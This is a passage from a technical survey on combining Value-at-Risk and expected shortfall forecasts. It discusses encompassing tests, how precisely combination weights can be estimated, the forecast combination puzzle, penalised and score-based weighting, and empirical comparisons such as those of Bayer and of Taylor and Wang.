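should therefore be close to zero. Quantile regression roughly imposes this condition for a constant and for the forecasts themselves. Giacomini and Komunjer estimate the weights by the generalised method of moments, which can add other variables, such as the previous day's return, and brings all the averages as close to zero as possible. They had to adapt the method because the exceedance indicator jumps from 0 to 1 and so has no useful derivative.

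In their encompassing test, forecast A makes forecast B redundant if the best combination gives A a weight of one and B a weight of zero. The test measures how far the estimated weights are from (1, 0), relative to their standard errors, and a second test does the same for (0, 1). If only the second test rejects, the forecaster can drop B, and if only the first rejects, the forecaster can drop A. If both reject, neither forecast is sufficient alone, and they take this as a reason to combine the two. If neither rejects, the result is inconclusive.

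Giacomini and Komunjer applied the test to four popular VaR models. They tested each forecast with the errors in its estimated parameters included, which fits the argument for pooling forecasts.

Both tests can reject even when one forecast adds no information to the other. Suppose A is 90% of the true VaR, and B is 80% of it plus some noise. B adds nothing to A, which only needs rescaling. The best weights are therefore (1.11, 0), and with enough data the tests reject both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Restricting the weights to lie between zero and one avoids this problem. *Encompassing Tests for Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall Multi-Step Forecasts* (2020) imposes this restriction on all pairs of eleven risk models. It still finds many pairs where both tests reject, and concludes that combining with the estimated weights is better than using either model. This conclusion is too strong because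 the tests concern the best possible weights, and the estimated weights contain errors.

Other results vary by asset. Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann (2019), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall*, often found support for combining ES forecasts for IBM stock, but less often for the S&P 500 and the German DAX. They suggest this is because the indices are already diversified, but it is not obvious why diversifying the risks of member companies would make the errors of different models more alike. For commodities, Ratuszny, in *Risk Modeling of Commodities using CAViaR Models, the Encompassing Method*, found that neither the encompassing method nor combining improved VaR forecasts.

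### Choosing weights to pass the coverage tests

Halbleib and Pohlmeier (2012), in *Improving the value at risk forecasts*, proposed choosing the weights so that the combined forecast passes the tests that supervisors and researchers will apply. The article is the published version of Chiriac and Pohlmeier (2010); Halbleib is Chiriac's later name. In their coverage method, they look for an intercept and a weight such that exceedances occur at the rate α and are no more likely on the day after an exceedance. They compared this method with a quantile regression, and both methods combined two forecasts with weights that sum to one.

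The 2010 paper first estimated and tested the weights on the same 510 crisis days. The quantile regressions had exceedance rates between 0.78% and 1.37%, but fitting and testing on the same data almost guaranteed this. With two coefficients and 510 days, a quantile regression leaves four or five returns below the combined VaR and two exactly on it, so the count is between four and seven, or 0.78% to 1.37% of days. Fuertes and Olmo (2013) describe their quantile-regression combination as meeting the coverage criterion "by construction".

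The coverage method usually had exactly five exceedances, but in one case it had 37, or 7.25%. An intercept can always bring the in-sample rate close to 1%, so the numerical search must have failed to find the minimum. Chiriac and Pohlmeier had tried to prevent this by smoothing the exceedance indicator and using a search method designed to escape local minima.

Even a perfect search would not determine the weights, because many very different weights can satisfy the two conditions equally well. With 510 days, any weight does so if its intercept leaves five exceedances with no two on consecutive days.

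The out-of-sample results are more informative. Chiriac and Pohlmeier started with 250 days of crisis data, re-estimated the weights every day, and forecast about 250 days from July 2008, a period that includes the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Across 114 combinations, the exceedance rate averaged 1.3% for the coverage method, with a maximum of 2.4%, and 1.4% for quantile regression, with a maximum of 2.8%. Nearly all of the individual forecasts in these combinations had rates between 1.4% and 4.6% from September 2008, so combining them was a large improvement.

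However, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from combining. Some combinations used two versions of RiskMetrics with the same fixed parameter, one with normal and one with Student-t shocks. Both versions have the same volatility, so their VaRs are proportional. If the VaRs are −2.33 and −2.61 times volatility, for example, weights of −1.4 and 2.4 give −3.00 times volatility. Such a combination uses crisis data to re-estimate the tail of the shocks, much as filtered historical simulation does. A fair comparison would also recalibrate a single forecast on the same data. None of the combinations included the GARCH model with an extreme-value tail, which had done well in the crisis when estimated on data starting in 1987.

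The quantile-regression weights were mostly stable, except between mid-September and the start of December 2008. Chiriac and Pohlmeier see this stability as evidence of robustness. But a return far above the combined VaR barely affects a quantile regression, so the weights will usually look stable until exceedances occur. The coverage weights were more volatile.

### The standard error of a weight

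Bayer (2017), in *Combining Value-at-Risk Forecasts Using Penalized Quantile Regression*, gives the large-sample variance of the intercept and weights as

α(1 − α) G⁻¹ M G⁻¹ / n

X is a column containing a 1 for the intercept and the day's forecasts. M is the expected value of XX′, the matrix of products of X's entries. G is the expected value of f XX′, where f is the density of the return at the combined VaR, given the forecasts. With only an intercept, M is 1 and G is f, so the formula becomes the variance of a sample quantile, α(1 − α)/(n f²). If the density is the same every day, the variance of the weights is that variance multiplied by M⁻¹.

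When forecasts are nearly collinear, meaning that one is almost a linear function of the others, M is close to singular and some entries of M⁻¹ are very large. Bayer found correlations above 99% between some of his forecasts.

The effect is easiest to see with two forecasts, no intercept and weights that sum to one. The combined VaR is then q₂ + w(q₁ − q₂), so only the difference between the forecasts provides information about w. With constant density,

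standard error of w = standard error of a sample quantile / typical difference between the forecasts

where the typical difference is the root mean square. The table gives this standard error at the 1% level for normal returns with a standard deviation of 1%.

| Typical difference between forecasts | 250 days | 1,000 days | 5,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 2.36 | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 points | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
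| 0.5 points | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 point | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

With four years of data (about 1,000 days) and forecasts that typically differ by 0.25 percentage points, a 95% confidence interval for the weight extends 0.93 in each direction. If the estimate is 0.5, the interval includes both zero and one, so the forecaster cannot rule out that either forecast is redundant. An estimate between zero and one can differ significantly from both only if its standard error is below 0.26. With 1,000 days of data, an encompassing test can therefore clearly support a weighted average only if the forecasts typically differ by almost half a percentage point.

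Combination weights are much easier to estimate for forecasts of the mean return than for VaR forecasts. If returns are normal and the forecasts differ by the same amounts, the variance of the estimated weight is about fourteen times as large for the 1% VaR as for the mean. A risk manager would therefore need about 14,000 days of returns to estimate a VaR weight as precisely as a weight for the mean can be estimated from 1,000 days.

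### When similar forecasts move apart

An unstable weight has little effect on losses while the forecasts are close. Suppose two forecasts are −2.00% and −2.05%. Weights of 0.5 each give a combined VaR of −2.03%, and weights of 3 and −2 give −1.90%. If the forecasts stayed this close throughout a period, the two combinations would have similar tick losses. With 1,000 days of normal returns and a constant difference of 0.05 percentage points, the standard error of the weight is 2.4, so an estimate of 3 would not be surprising even if the best weight were 0.5.

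| Individual forecasts | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 3 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00% and −2.05% | −2.03% | −1.90% |
| −3% and −5% | −4% | +1% |

If a shock moves the forecasts to −3% and −5%, equal weights give −4%. The other weights give +1%, which would mean a 99% chance that the portfolio gains more than 1% tomorrow. This combination performs worst when the models disagree, and the earlier comparisons found that they disagree most in crises.

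The error in the combined VaR is the error in the weight times that day's difference between the forecasts. The standard error of the weight is inversely proportional to the typical difference, so on a day with a typical difference, the combined VaR has the same standard error as a sample quantile. With 1,000 days, this is 0.12 points, however similar the forecasts are. On a day when the difference is four times as large as usual, it is 0.47 points.

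In large samples, if future forecasts vary together in the same way as past ones, the average error in the combined VaR depends on the number of weights, not on how collinear the forecasts are. This qualifies Bayer's argument that collinearity increases the prediction error by making the weights more variable. Collinearity is dangerous because the way the forecasts vary together can change. If they always stay proportional, as with the two versions of RiskMetrics, large offsetting weights are harmless.

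### Eighteen coefficients and eighteen exceedances

Estimating many weights at once is a problem even if the pattern never changes. Bayer combined 17 forecasts of the 1% VaR, so his regression has 18 coefficients, including the intercept. The expected number of exceedances in a sample of 1,760 days, or seven years, is about 18, or about one per coefficient. The earlier regression for Citigroup stock had 2.5 per coefficient, and even its estimates depended heavily on the method.

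With constant density, the average variance of the combined VaR due to the coefficients is

p α(1 − α) / (n f²)

for p coefficients. That is the variance of a sample quantile estimated from n/p days. Eighteen coefficients and 1,760 days leave 98 days per coefficient, and for normal returns the standard error is 0.38 points, or 16% of VaR. Historical simulation with a single year of data has a standard error of 10%. The estimated weights can therefore add more noise than the pool was meant to remove, even though each individual forecast may be quite precise.

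With so few exceedances per coefficient, the formula itself is unreliable. The fitted combination passes exactly through 18 past returns, and the number of returns below it can range from zero to 17. At the extreme of zero, the combined VaR equals the return on 18 bad days and is never exceeded in the sample. The weights then reflect chance features of those days. When a new crash enters the sample, the combination may have to pass through a different set of returns, which can change every coefficient at once.

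Constraints and penalties on the weights reduce this freedom but introduce some bias. Dropping forecasts before estimating the weights has a similar effect, but the forecaster then has to choose which ones to drop, usually using the same data.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Researchers who combine forecasts of means, such as economic growth, have long found that estimated weights often fail to beat a simple average. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, because the weights are supposed to be optimal. Bates and Granger derived the weights in 1969 for unbiased forecasts and squared error. As *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) writes them for any number of forecasts, they are

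w = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors and ι is a column of ones.

If two forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the optimal weight on the better forecast is 0.59. The optimal combination has an error variance of 0.818, compared with 0.828 for a simple average, so knowing the exact weights would reduce the variance by only 1.2%.

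Smith and Wallis argued in 2009 that errors in the estimated weights can easily outweigh such a small gain. They expected a simple average to be more accurate than a combination with estimated weights, and advised anyone who does estimate weights to ignore the correlations between forecast errors. Ignoring them makes the weights steadier. With a correlation of 0.95 in the example, the optimal weights become 1.38 and −0.38, and they would swap if the other forecast were better by the same margin. Weights based only on the variances would be 0.55 and 0.45. Smith and Wallis also noted that in one well-known example the advantage of the simple average was too small to matter in practice.

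Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain the effect mathematically. The usual proof that optimal weights are best treats the weights as fixed numbers, although in practice they are estimates. If an estimated weight w is independent of the forecasts y₁ and y₂, the variance of the combination increases by

var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂)

If w is correlated with the difference between the forecasts, which is likely when both come from the same data, the combination is also biased, even though the individual forecasts are not. An intercept can remove this bias on average, but the combination is no longer guaranteed to beat equal weights, or even the individual forecasts.

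Moving the weight away from its optimum increases the variance by the square of the distance moved times var(y₁ − y₂). An estimated weight that is right on average and independent of the forecasts therefore beats equal weights only if its standard error is smaller than the distance between the optimal weight and one half. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would have to be below 0.09.

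This condition is only an approximation for VaR, but it is demanding. With 1,000 days and a typical difference of 0.25 points, the standard error of the estimated weight was 0.47. Freely estimated weights would then beat equal weights only if the optimal weight were below 0.03 or above 0.97, in which case using one model alone would work almost as well.

Elliott and Liao (2025) show in *Combining Forecasts* that optimal weights often improve little on equal weights. Estimation error can explain the forecast combination puzzle only if this gain is small. Equal weights are exactly optimal whenever every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum. This happens when all forecasts are equally accurate and all pairs have the same correlation, but also in many other cases.

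Elliott and Liao tested how realistic such cases are on forecasts of US economic growth from 1968 to 2019. Forecasters had similar error variances, and their errors were all positively correlated, usually strongly. For 6,648 groups of three forecasters, they compared estimated weights with a simple average, which was better out of sample in about half of the groups. Estimated weights thus brought no reliable benefit to justify the extra work, though they were not generally worse.

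When the forecasts are equally accurate and no error correlation is negative, the optimal combination is simple in the cases where equal weights do worst. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors, and the errors of a third have a correlation of 0.5 with those of each of the first two. The optimal combination drops the third forecast and averages the other two. Averaging all three raises the error variance by 11%. Much of the possible gain in such cases comes from choosing which forecasts to include, and precise weights matter less.

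According to Elliott and Liao, estimating the weights of m forecasts from T observations increases the squared-error loss by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T, which is 0.9% for 17 forecasts and 1,760 days. For the 1% VaR, the corresponding increase is about 6.3% of the minimum tick loss, using the large-sample variance and assuming normal returns. Estimating the weights is then justified only if equal weights produce errors of about 15% of VaR that the optimal weights would remove.

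These calculations assume that the optimal weights never change. If a slow model is better in calm markets and a fast one in a crisis, a regression over the whole period estimates weights for an average of the two conditions, and those weights may suit neither. A shorter estimation window could follow the change but would contain even fewer exceedances.

### What carries over to tick loss

Smith and Wallis, Claeskens and colleagues, and Elliott and Liao all assume squared error in their explanations of the puzzle. The forecaster cannot observe VaR forecast errors, so the covariance matrix in the Bates–Granger formula is not available. Squared error also splits into bias and variance, but Bayer notes that no equally simple split is known for the tick loss.

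The central result still holds because it depends only on the loss being convex. If the estimation error in the weights is independent of the day's forecasts and return, the expected tick loss with random weights is at least as high as with the weights fixed at their averages. For small errors, the increase is also similar in size to the increase under squared error, because the expected tick loss is nearly quadratic around its minimum.

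For large errors, the squared-error formulas understate the increase in expected loss from a combined VaR that is too close to zero. With normal returns and a 1% VaR of −2.33%, a forecast of −1.83% raises the expected tick loss by 0.0049, while one of −2.83% raises it by 0.0023. The quadratic approximation gives 0.0033 for both. Noisy weights that sometimes push the VaR towards zero, or even above it, therefore raise the expected loss by more than the theory for mean forecasts suggests.

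## Ways to restrict the weights, and what they achieved

Bayer's regression on 17 forecasts had 18 coefficients and about 18 expected exceedances. A forecaster who wants unequal weights without waiting for more exceedances has to estimate fewer parameters or limit how far the estimates can move. The table shows the number of free parameters in various schemes for combining M forecasts.

| Scheme | Free parameters | 17 forecasts | 90 forecasts |
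|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-negative weights that sum to one | M − 1 | 16 | 89 |
| The same, with an intercept | M | 17 | 90 |
| Unrestricted quantile regression | M + 1 | 18 | 91 |
| Minimum score, for VaR and ES | 2(M − 1) | 32 | 178 |

For comparison, 1,000 days contain 10 expected exceedances of the 1% VaR and 25 of the 2.5% VaR.

### Non-negative weights that sum to one

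Weights that are non-negative and sum to one are called convex. The forecaster minimises the total tick loss of

v = w₁q₁ + … + w_M q_M, with every w_m ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_M = 1

over past days. This rules out combinations such as 3 and −2, which can give absurd forecasts when two similar models move apart.

Suppose two forecasts typically differ by 0.25 percentage points, the best weight on the first is 0.5, and the forecaster has 250 days of normally distributed returns. The unrestricted estimate of the weight has a standard error of 0.94, so it falls below zero in about 30% of samples and above one in another 30%. Restricting the weight to between zero and one moves these estimates to exactly zero or one. This cuts the root mean squared error of the weight from 0.94 to 0.43, but in about 60% of samples all the weight goes to one forecast.

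Equal weights would have been exactly right in this example. If the best weight were one, equal weights would be off by 0.5, and the restricted estimate would also have a root mean squared error of 0.50. So with one year of data, estimating a convex weight is no more accurate than averaging, even when all the weight should go to one of the two models.

### Penalties on large weights

Instead of imposing fixed limits, a forecaster can add a penalty to the average tick loss. The elastic net minimises

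average tick loss + λ[δ Σ|w_m| + (1 − δ) Σw_m²/2]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and δ its form. With δ = 1 it is the lasso, which can set weights to exactly zero. With δ = 0 it is the ridge penalty, which shrinks weights but keeps all the forecasts. The regression still has M + 1 coefficients, but they can't move as freely.

The intercept is not penalized. As λ grows, the weights go to zero, leaving only the intercept, which then equals the sample quantile of past returns. A very strong penalty therefore turns the combination into historical simulation, not a simple average.

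The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ridge penalises the sum of their squares. Weights of 3 and −2 give sums of 5 and 13, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give 1 and 0.5, so both penalties are lower for the even split. For weights of 1 and 0, both sums are 1. The lasso penalty is therefore the same for 1 and 0 as for the even split, and if two forecasts are nearly identical, chance largely determines which one the lasso keeps. The ridge penalty is lower when the two forecasts share the weight.

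The lasso has no effect on convex weights for the same reason. Their absolute values always sum to one, so the penalty is λ whatever the weights are, and adding a constant does not move the minimum. The ridge penalty still works, because for convex weights

Σw_m² = 1/M + Σ(w_m − 1/M)²

and this is smallest when all weights equal 1/M. Combined with convexity, the ridge penalty therefore pulls the weights towards equality instead of towards zero.

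### Weights based on past scores

James Taylor proposed two schemes in 2020 for combining VaR and ES forecasts. In the relative-score scheme, the weight on model m is

w_m = exp(−λS_m) / Σ exp(−λS_k)

where S_m is the model's total joint score over past days and the sum runs over all models. The same weights apply to VaR and ES. The only parameter is λ, which here sets how strongly the weights respond to past scores. With λ near zero the result is the simple average, and with a very large λ it is the model with the best past score.

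In the earlier example with VaR forecasts of −2.0% and −2.5%, a third exceedance in 250 days moved all the weight from one forecast to the other. Under the relative-score formula with tick loss, the size of the shift would depend on λ. The weight on the milder forecast would fall from 0.56 to 0.44 with λ = 1, and from 0.92 to 0.08 with λ = 10.

The formula also ignores correlations between errors. If a pool contains twelve nearly identical GARCH models, they receive twelve shares of the weight.

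The minimum-score scheme is much more flexible. It uses one set of convex weights, w, for VaR, and another, u, for the gap between VaR and ES:

VaR = Σ w_m v_m

ES = VaR − Σ u_m (v_m − e_m)

Here v_m and e_m are model m's VaR and ES. Combining the gaps between VaR and ES separately ensures that the combined ES is never milder than the combined VaR. The forecaster chooses both sets of weights to minimise the joint score. With 90 models, Taylor and Wang estimate 178 free weights from 1,800 days, in which about 45 exceedances of the 2.5% VaR are expected. That is about four weights per exceedance.

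Taylor and Wang therefore also tried a version with ridge penalties, λ₁Σw_m² + λ₂Σu_m². They chose λ₁ and λ₂ by estimating the weights on 75% of the window and scoring them on the remaining 450 days. Only about 11 exceedances are expected in those 450 days, so the strength of the penalties is also hard to estimate.

Another method lets the weights change with market conditions by mixing the simple average with the relative-score combination. The weight on the simple average is 1/(1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁z)), where z is the average VaR forecast. This adds only two parameters, β₀ and β₁. For the FTSE 100, the simple average tended to get less weight when volatility was high.

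### Bayer's comparison on thirty stocks

Bayer forecast the 1% VaR of 30 large US companies, nearly all members of the Dow Jones index in 2015. His 17 models were a normal distribution, two kinds of historical simulation, RiskMetrics, four versions of CAViaR, and the nine combinations of three GARCH-type volatility equations with three treatments of the shocks. He evaluated the forecasts over 2,014 days, from January 2007 to December 2014, and also split this period into a crisis half and a calm half.

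He re-estimated the weights every day on all data since January 2000 and chose the penalty in three ways:

- **Information criterion.** For the lasso only, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a charge of ln(t)/(2t) to the logarithm of the average tick loss for each non-zero weight, where t is the number of days.
- **Cross-validation.** For each candidate λ, he forecast each past day using only the days before it, starting after four years, and kept the λ with the lowest average loss. At the start of 2007, this left three years with about eight expected exceedances.
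- **A cap on the weights.** He set λ so that the absolute weights summed to at most 0.8. As printed, the rule takes the largest λ that satisfies this, but that would set every weight to zero, so he presumably means the smallest.

The information criterion penalised too weakly, and the formulas suggest this is because its penalty is smaller than the average gain from fitting noise. With normal returns and 1,760 days, adding a useless forecast to a regression is expected to lower the average tick loss in the estimation sample by about 0.40%, but the BIC penalty is only 0.21%. Both figures shrink as the sample grows, and the penalty would exceed the average gain only after more than a million days.

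Bayer applied the dynamic quantile test to each stock. Over the full period, it rejected unrestricted quantile regression most often and the lasso with the BIC nearly as often. The other combinations had fewer rejections than the individual models, and convex quantile regression was among the methods with the fewest. With the cap of 0.8, the lasso and the elastic net each had one p-value below 10% across the 30 stocks, where a correct forecast should have about three, and neither had any below 1%.

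During the crisis, these two still had no rejections at the 1% level, whereas every individual model except the Student-t GARCH had at least five.

Two common ways of using past performance did worse than a plain average. Bayer's trimmed mean, which averages the four models with the lowest past tick loss, had more rejections than the average of all 17. Using only the model with the best past performance did worse than averaging, and worse than many individual models. Both results would be expected if a few exceedances largely determine the ranking.

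The methods were much closer on tick loss. The table shows the number of stocks, out of 30, for which each method stayed in the 75% model confidence set, followed by its average p-value. A higher p-value means weaker evidence for eliminating the method.

| Method | Full period | Crisis | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, cap of 0.8 | 30 (0.86) | 30 (0.88) | 25 (0.68) |
| Ridge, cap of 0.8 | 30 (0.84) | 29 (0.82) | 28 (0.70) |
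| Lasso, BIC | 24 (0.54) | 24 (0.60) | 23 (0.59) |
| Convex quantile regression | 29 (0.78) | 28 (0.77) | 24 (0.65) |
| Unrestricted quantile regression | 19 (0.37) | 22 (0.46) | 24 (0.55) |
| Simple mean | 29 (0.84) | 27 (0.75) | 29 (0.84) |
| Mean of the four past best | 29 (0.79) | 28 (0.75) | 27 (0.75) |
| Past best model | 27 (0.71) | 29 (0.69) | 28 (0.76) |
| EGARCH with Student-t shocks, alone | 30 (0.90) | 30 (0.87) | 29 (0.88) |

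Bayer concludes that "complexity pays off" when combining VaR forecasts, and that the forecast combination puzzle therefore does not arise. The backtests support this better than the tick losses do. On tick loss, the lasso and the simple mean were almost level over the full period, and the mean was ahead in the calm period. The most complex method, unrestricted regression, did badly throughout.

The regressions, including the convex one, also have an advantage in the backtests that has little to do with their weights, because only they have an intercept. Bayer notes that the combinations without one tended to have exceedance rates above 1%, which an intercept corrects with a single parameter. He did not include a simple mean plus an estimated intercept, which would have been a fairer competitor.

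On average, the lasso and the elastic net used no more than six forecasts, and one forecast often dominated. For AT&T, nearly all the weight went to RiskMetrics and a GARCH-type model with normal shocks. RiskMetrics was one of the worst models on its own, and Bayer suggests that the regressions favour it because it has no estimated parameters. Another possible explanation is that its volatility forecast is useful but its VaR understates the risk, an error that the regression intercept can partly correct.

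Some of the tuning also used information a forecaster would not have had. Bayer chose the estimation window by comparing losses over the evaluation period, and based the cap of 0.8 on the sums of weights from cross-validation. The exact cap mattered little, since any value between 0.75 and 1.0 gave at most two rejections at the 1% level.

*Combining Value-at-Risk forecasts using penalized quantile regressions* (Bayer, 2018), the journal version, reports that penalised regressions beat the individual models on tick loss as well. In the working paper, one individual model, the EGARCH with Student-t shocks, had a higher average p-value over the full period than every combination. But a risk manager could not have identified that model in 2007, and choosing a model by past performance gave much worse results.

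The method of Shan and Yang, another of the nine competing combinations, uses the relative-score formula with tick loss and a fixed λ of 1. Its average p-value was 0.84, the same as the simple mean's, probably because its weights were almost equal. Bayer measures returns as fractions, so a typical daily tick loss is below 0.001. If one model's average loss were 0.0007 and another's were 10% higher for seven years, the second would still get 88% as much weight as the first.

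### Dropping models before averaging

A forecaster can also use past data only to decide which models to keep. *Combining Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall forecasts via the Model Confidence Set* (Amendola, Candila and colleagues, 2024) does this for 32 models and nine share indices. Each day, the model confidence set is run on the joint scores of the last 1,000 days, and the remaining models are combined. If the scores are too similar to separate the models, nearly all of them remain, and an equal-weight combination is close to the simple average of the whole pool. A small number of exceedances therefore does less harm here than in a regression, which always produces specific weights.

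The combinations used equal, relative-score or minimum-score weights, and included either all the models or only the survivors. A further version replaced each day's score with a smoothed score, equal to 6% of that day's score plus 94% of the previous smoothed score. The table shows the number of indices, out of nine, for which a combination passed all six backtests and stayed in a final model confidence set.

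| Coverage level and weights | All models | Survivors | Survivors, smoothed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, equal | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2.5%, relative score | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2.5%, minimum score | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1%, equal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1%, relative score | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 1%, minimum score | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Selection with ordinary scores helped the equal-weight average at the 2.5% level but not at the 1% level, where exceedances are scarcer. This selection did not help relative-score weights at either level. Without selection, relative-score weights, which have a single parameter, did at least as well as the minimum-score scheme, which has 62 free weights. The best individual models also reached 5 at both levels.

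Most of the improvement came from smoothing the scores. If the test averages the smoothed scores over the 1,000-day window, smoothing reduces the emphasis on recent days, whereas Amendola and colleagues say it increases it. The last day's score would get only 6% of its normal weight, because it enters just one smoothed value. Smoothing also makes the scores strongly dependent from day to day. Unless the resampling uses long blocks of days, the test will seem more precise than it is and eliminate too many models, which would explain why far fewer models survived.

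Differences of one or two indices are also weak evidence. The S&P 500 evaluation covered 876 days, with only 22 expected exceedances at the 2.5% level and 9 at the 1% level. All nine indices also went through the pandemic crash of 2020. For the Shanghai index, changing the 6% to either 3% or 9% removed one of the smoothed combinations from the final set.

When a forecaster selects among models, one exceedance can decide whether a model is kept or dropped. Bagging adds no information about the tail, but it makes the weights steadier by repeating the selection on many resampled versions of the past data and averaging the results. If the forecaster chooses between the earlier forecasts of −2.0% and −2.5% by lower tick loss, the −2.0% forecast is picked in 68% of resamples for a year with two exceedances and in 42% for a year with three. Its weight therefore falls from 0.68 to 0.42 with bagging,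 instead of from one to zero.

*Bagged Pretested Forecast Combination for Tail Risk Measures* applies bagging to model selection with the model confidence set. It covers 90 stocks and more than 60 models, with data from the 2008 and Covid crises. The gains were clearest when the models disagreed strongly, which fits the convexity argument because the return is then more likely to fall between the forecasts.

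### What optimal averaging guarantees

Statisticians have also proved that some estimated weights are optimal in large samples. Gu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions*, prove this for a class of loss functions that includes the tick loss. They combine regression models with different predictors. They split the data randomly into several groups, predict each group with models fitted to the others, and choose the convex weights that minimise the total loss of these predictions.

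They prove that when every model is wrong, the ratio of the excess loss from the estimated weights to the lowest excess loss that any convex weights could achieve approaches one as the sample grows. Excess loss leaves out the part that no forecast could avoid, so this result is more demanding than the same result for total tick loss, which barely changes with small errors in VaR. They also prove that when at least one model contains all the relevant predictors, the total weight on such models approaches one.

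The proofs assume that observations are independent and identically distributed, which daily returns are not. Bayer rejected random splitting for this reason. Some of his VaR forecasts still had autocorrelations above 50% after 250 days, so the groups would have been far from independent.

Jiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Model Averaging for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall Regression*, prove a similar result for VaR and ES together. They choose two sets of weights by leaving out one observation at a time. In the supplement, they assume that the ES stays away from zero and that the density of returns is bounded. Several of their error bounds contain the factor 1/α, which is 100 at the 1% level and 10 at the 10% level.

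Wu, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *Expected Shortfall Model Averaging*, split the problem into two stages. They first estimate VaR with the method of Gu and colleagues. For each past day with return r and estimated VaR v, they then calculate

v + (r − v)1{r ≤ v}/α

If v is the true VaR, the expected value of this quantity is the expected shortfall (ES). ES can therefore be estimated by ordinary least squares, with a second set of convex weights chosen by cross-validation.

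This makes the computation much easier and also shows how much depends on single days. With α at 1% and a VaR of −2.4%, the quantity is −2.4% on an ordinary day and −102.4% on a day with a return of −3.4%. With α at 5%, the second figure would be −22.4%.

Small errors in the first stage have little effect on the second-stage target, because the effect is proportional to the square of the error. With normal returns and a standard deviation of 1%, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the 1% VaR makes the ES target about 0.05 points too severe. However, if all the VaR models remain wrong as the sample grows, the guarantee applies to an ES calculated from the wrong VaR rather than to the true ES.

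All these theorems assume that the coverage level stays fixed while the number of days, and therefore the number of exceedances, grows without limit. They guarantee nothing for a forecaster who has ten exceedances. Convergence can also be slow. The bound on the first-stage error that Wu and colleagues quote contains a term that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data.

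Their simulations use coverage levels of 5% and 10% and samples of 100 to 400 observations, which gives 5 to 40 expected exceedances. With 5 expected exceedances and predictors that explained half of the variance, the two-stage method had an excess squared error of 0.55, compared with 1.12 for a regression on all the predictors and 1.82 for the joint method of Jiao and colleagues. When the predictors explained 90% of the variance, the regression did slightly better than the two-stage method, with an error of 2.28 against 2.36.

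An application to US economic growth is closer to daily risk management in how few exceedances it has. Wu and colleagues forecast the 5% VaR and ES with 64 candidate models. Their smallest samples were windows of 48 or 72 quarters, with 2.4 and 3.6 expected exceedances, about as many as in a year of daily returns at the 1% level. When the window had a fixed length and rolled forward, model averaging was less stable, and a penalised regression that selects predictors had the smallest errors. When the window expanded to include all past data, the two-stage method did best.

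## Whether pooling helped in large forecasting comparisons

The most useful benchmark for a combination is the model with the best record so far, because a forecaster who doesn't pool would usually pick that one. A typical member of the pool is easy to beat because the tick loss is convex, and the model that turns out best is a less useful benchmark because nobody can identify it in advance.

### Ninety methods on six stock indices

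Taylor and Wang combined up to 90 methods, compared with 5, 10 or 15 in the earlier VaR and ES studies they build on. They forecast the 2.5% VaR and ES of the Australian, German, British, Hong Kong, Japanese and main US share indices. Each day they re-estimated the individual models and the combinations on rolling windows of 1,800 days. The test covered the 1,800 days up to 19 May 2022, over which each index's returns would fall below a correct VaR forecast about 45 times.

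They compared 19 ways of combining forecasts with a rule that each day used the method with the lowest joint score over the estimation window. Their skill score is the percentage by which a forecast's average loss is lower than that of 250-day historical simulation. The table shows the skill scores for some of the rules, averaged over the six indices and five loss functions.

| Rule | 90 methods | 27 methods | 14 methods | 6 methods |
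|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past best method | 13.5 | 13.7 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| Simple average | 14.1 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| Median | 14.2 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average of distributions | 14.4 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| Relative score | 14.4 | 14.3 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Minimum score | 14.5 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Minimum score, ridge penalty | 14.3 | 14.2 | 14.4 | 14.6 |

In the pool of 90, all 19 combinations beat selection, but the margins were small. On tick loss alone, the skill scores were 15.4 for selection, 16.0 for the simple average and 16.4 for minimum-score weights. Tick loss was therefore 0.7% lower with the simple average than with selection, and 1.2% lower with minimum-score weights. For comparison, if returns are normal, a 2.5% VaR that is 6% too mild raises expected tick loss by about 0.7%. Nearly all of the improvement over historical simulation came from using better models, and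 pooling added at most one percentage point.

Pooled forecasts were also better calibrated. Taylor and Wang ran four tests on each of the six indices, or 24 per rule, at the 5% significance level, so a correct forecast should fail about one. Selection failed six and the simple average failed three, while minimum-score weights and the average of distributions failed none.

With 90 methods, the minimum-score scheme has about four free weights per expected exceedance, yet it surprisingly had the highest skill score of the individual schemes. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, which probably explains much of this. Moving weight between nearly identical GARCH models hardly changes the combined forecast. Moving weight away from historical simulation changes it much more, and past scores are much better at identifying such large differences in quality. The ridge penalty lowered the skill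 score in every pool.

### Why selection beat the simple average in a small pool

In the pool of six, selection scored 14.5 and the simple average 13.6. Two of the six, historical simulation with 250 days and RiskMetrics with normal shocks, were simple benchmarks. The other four were two GARCH models, a CAViaR model and a model based on expectiles, which are related to quantiles. A simple average gives the two benchmarks a third of the total weight, compared with only a tenth for similar simple methods in the pool of 90.

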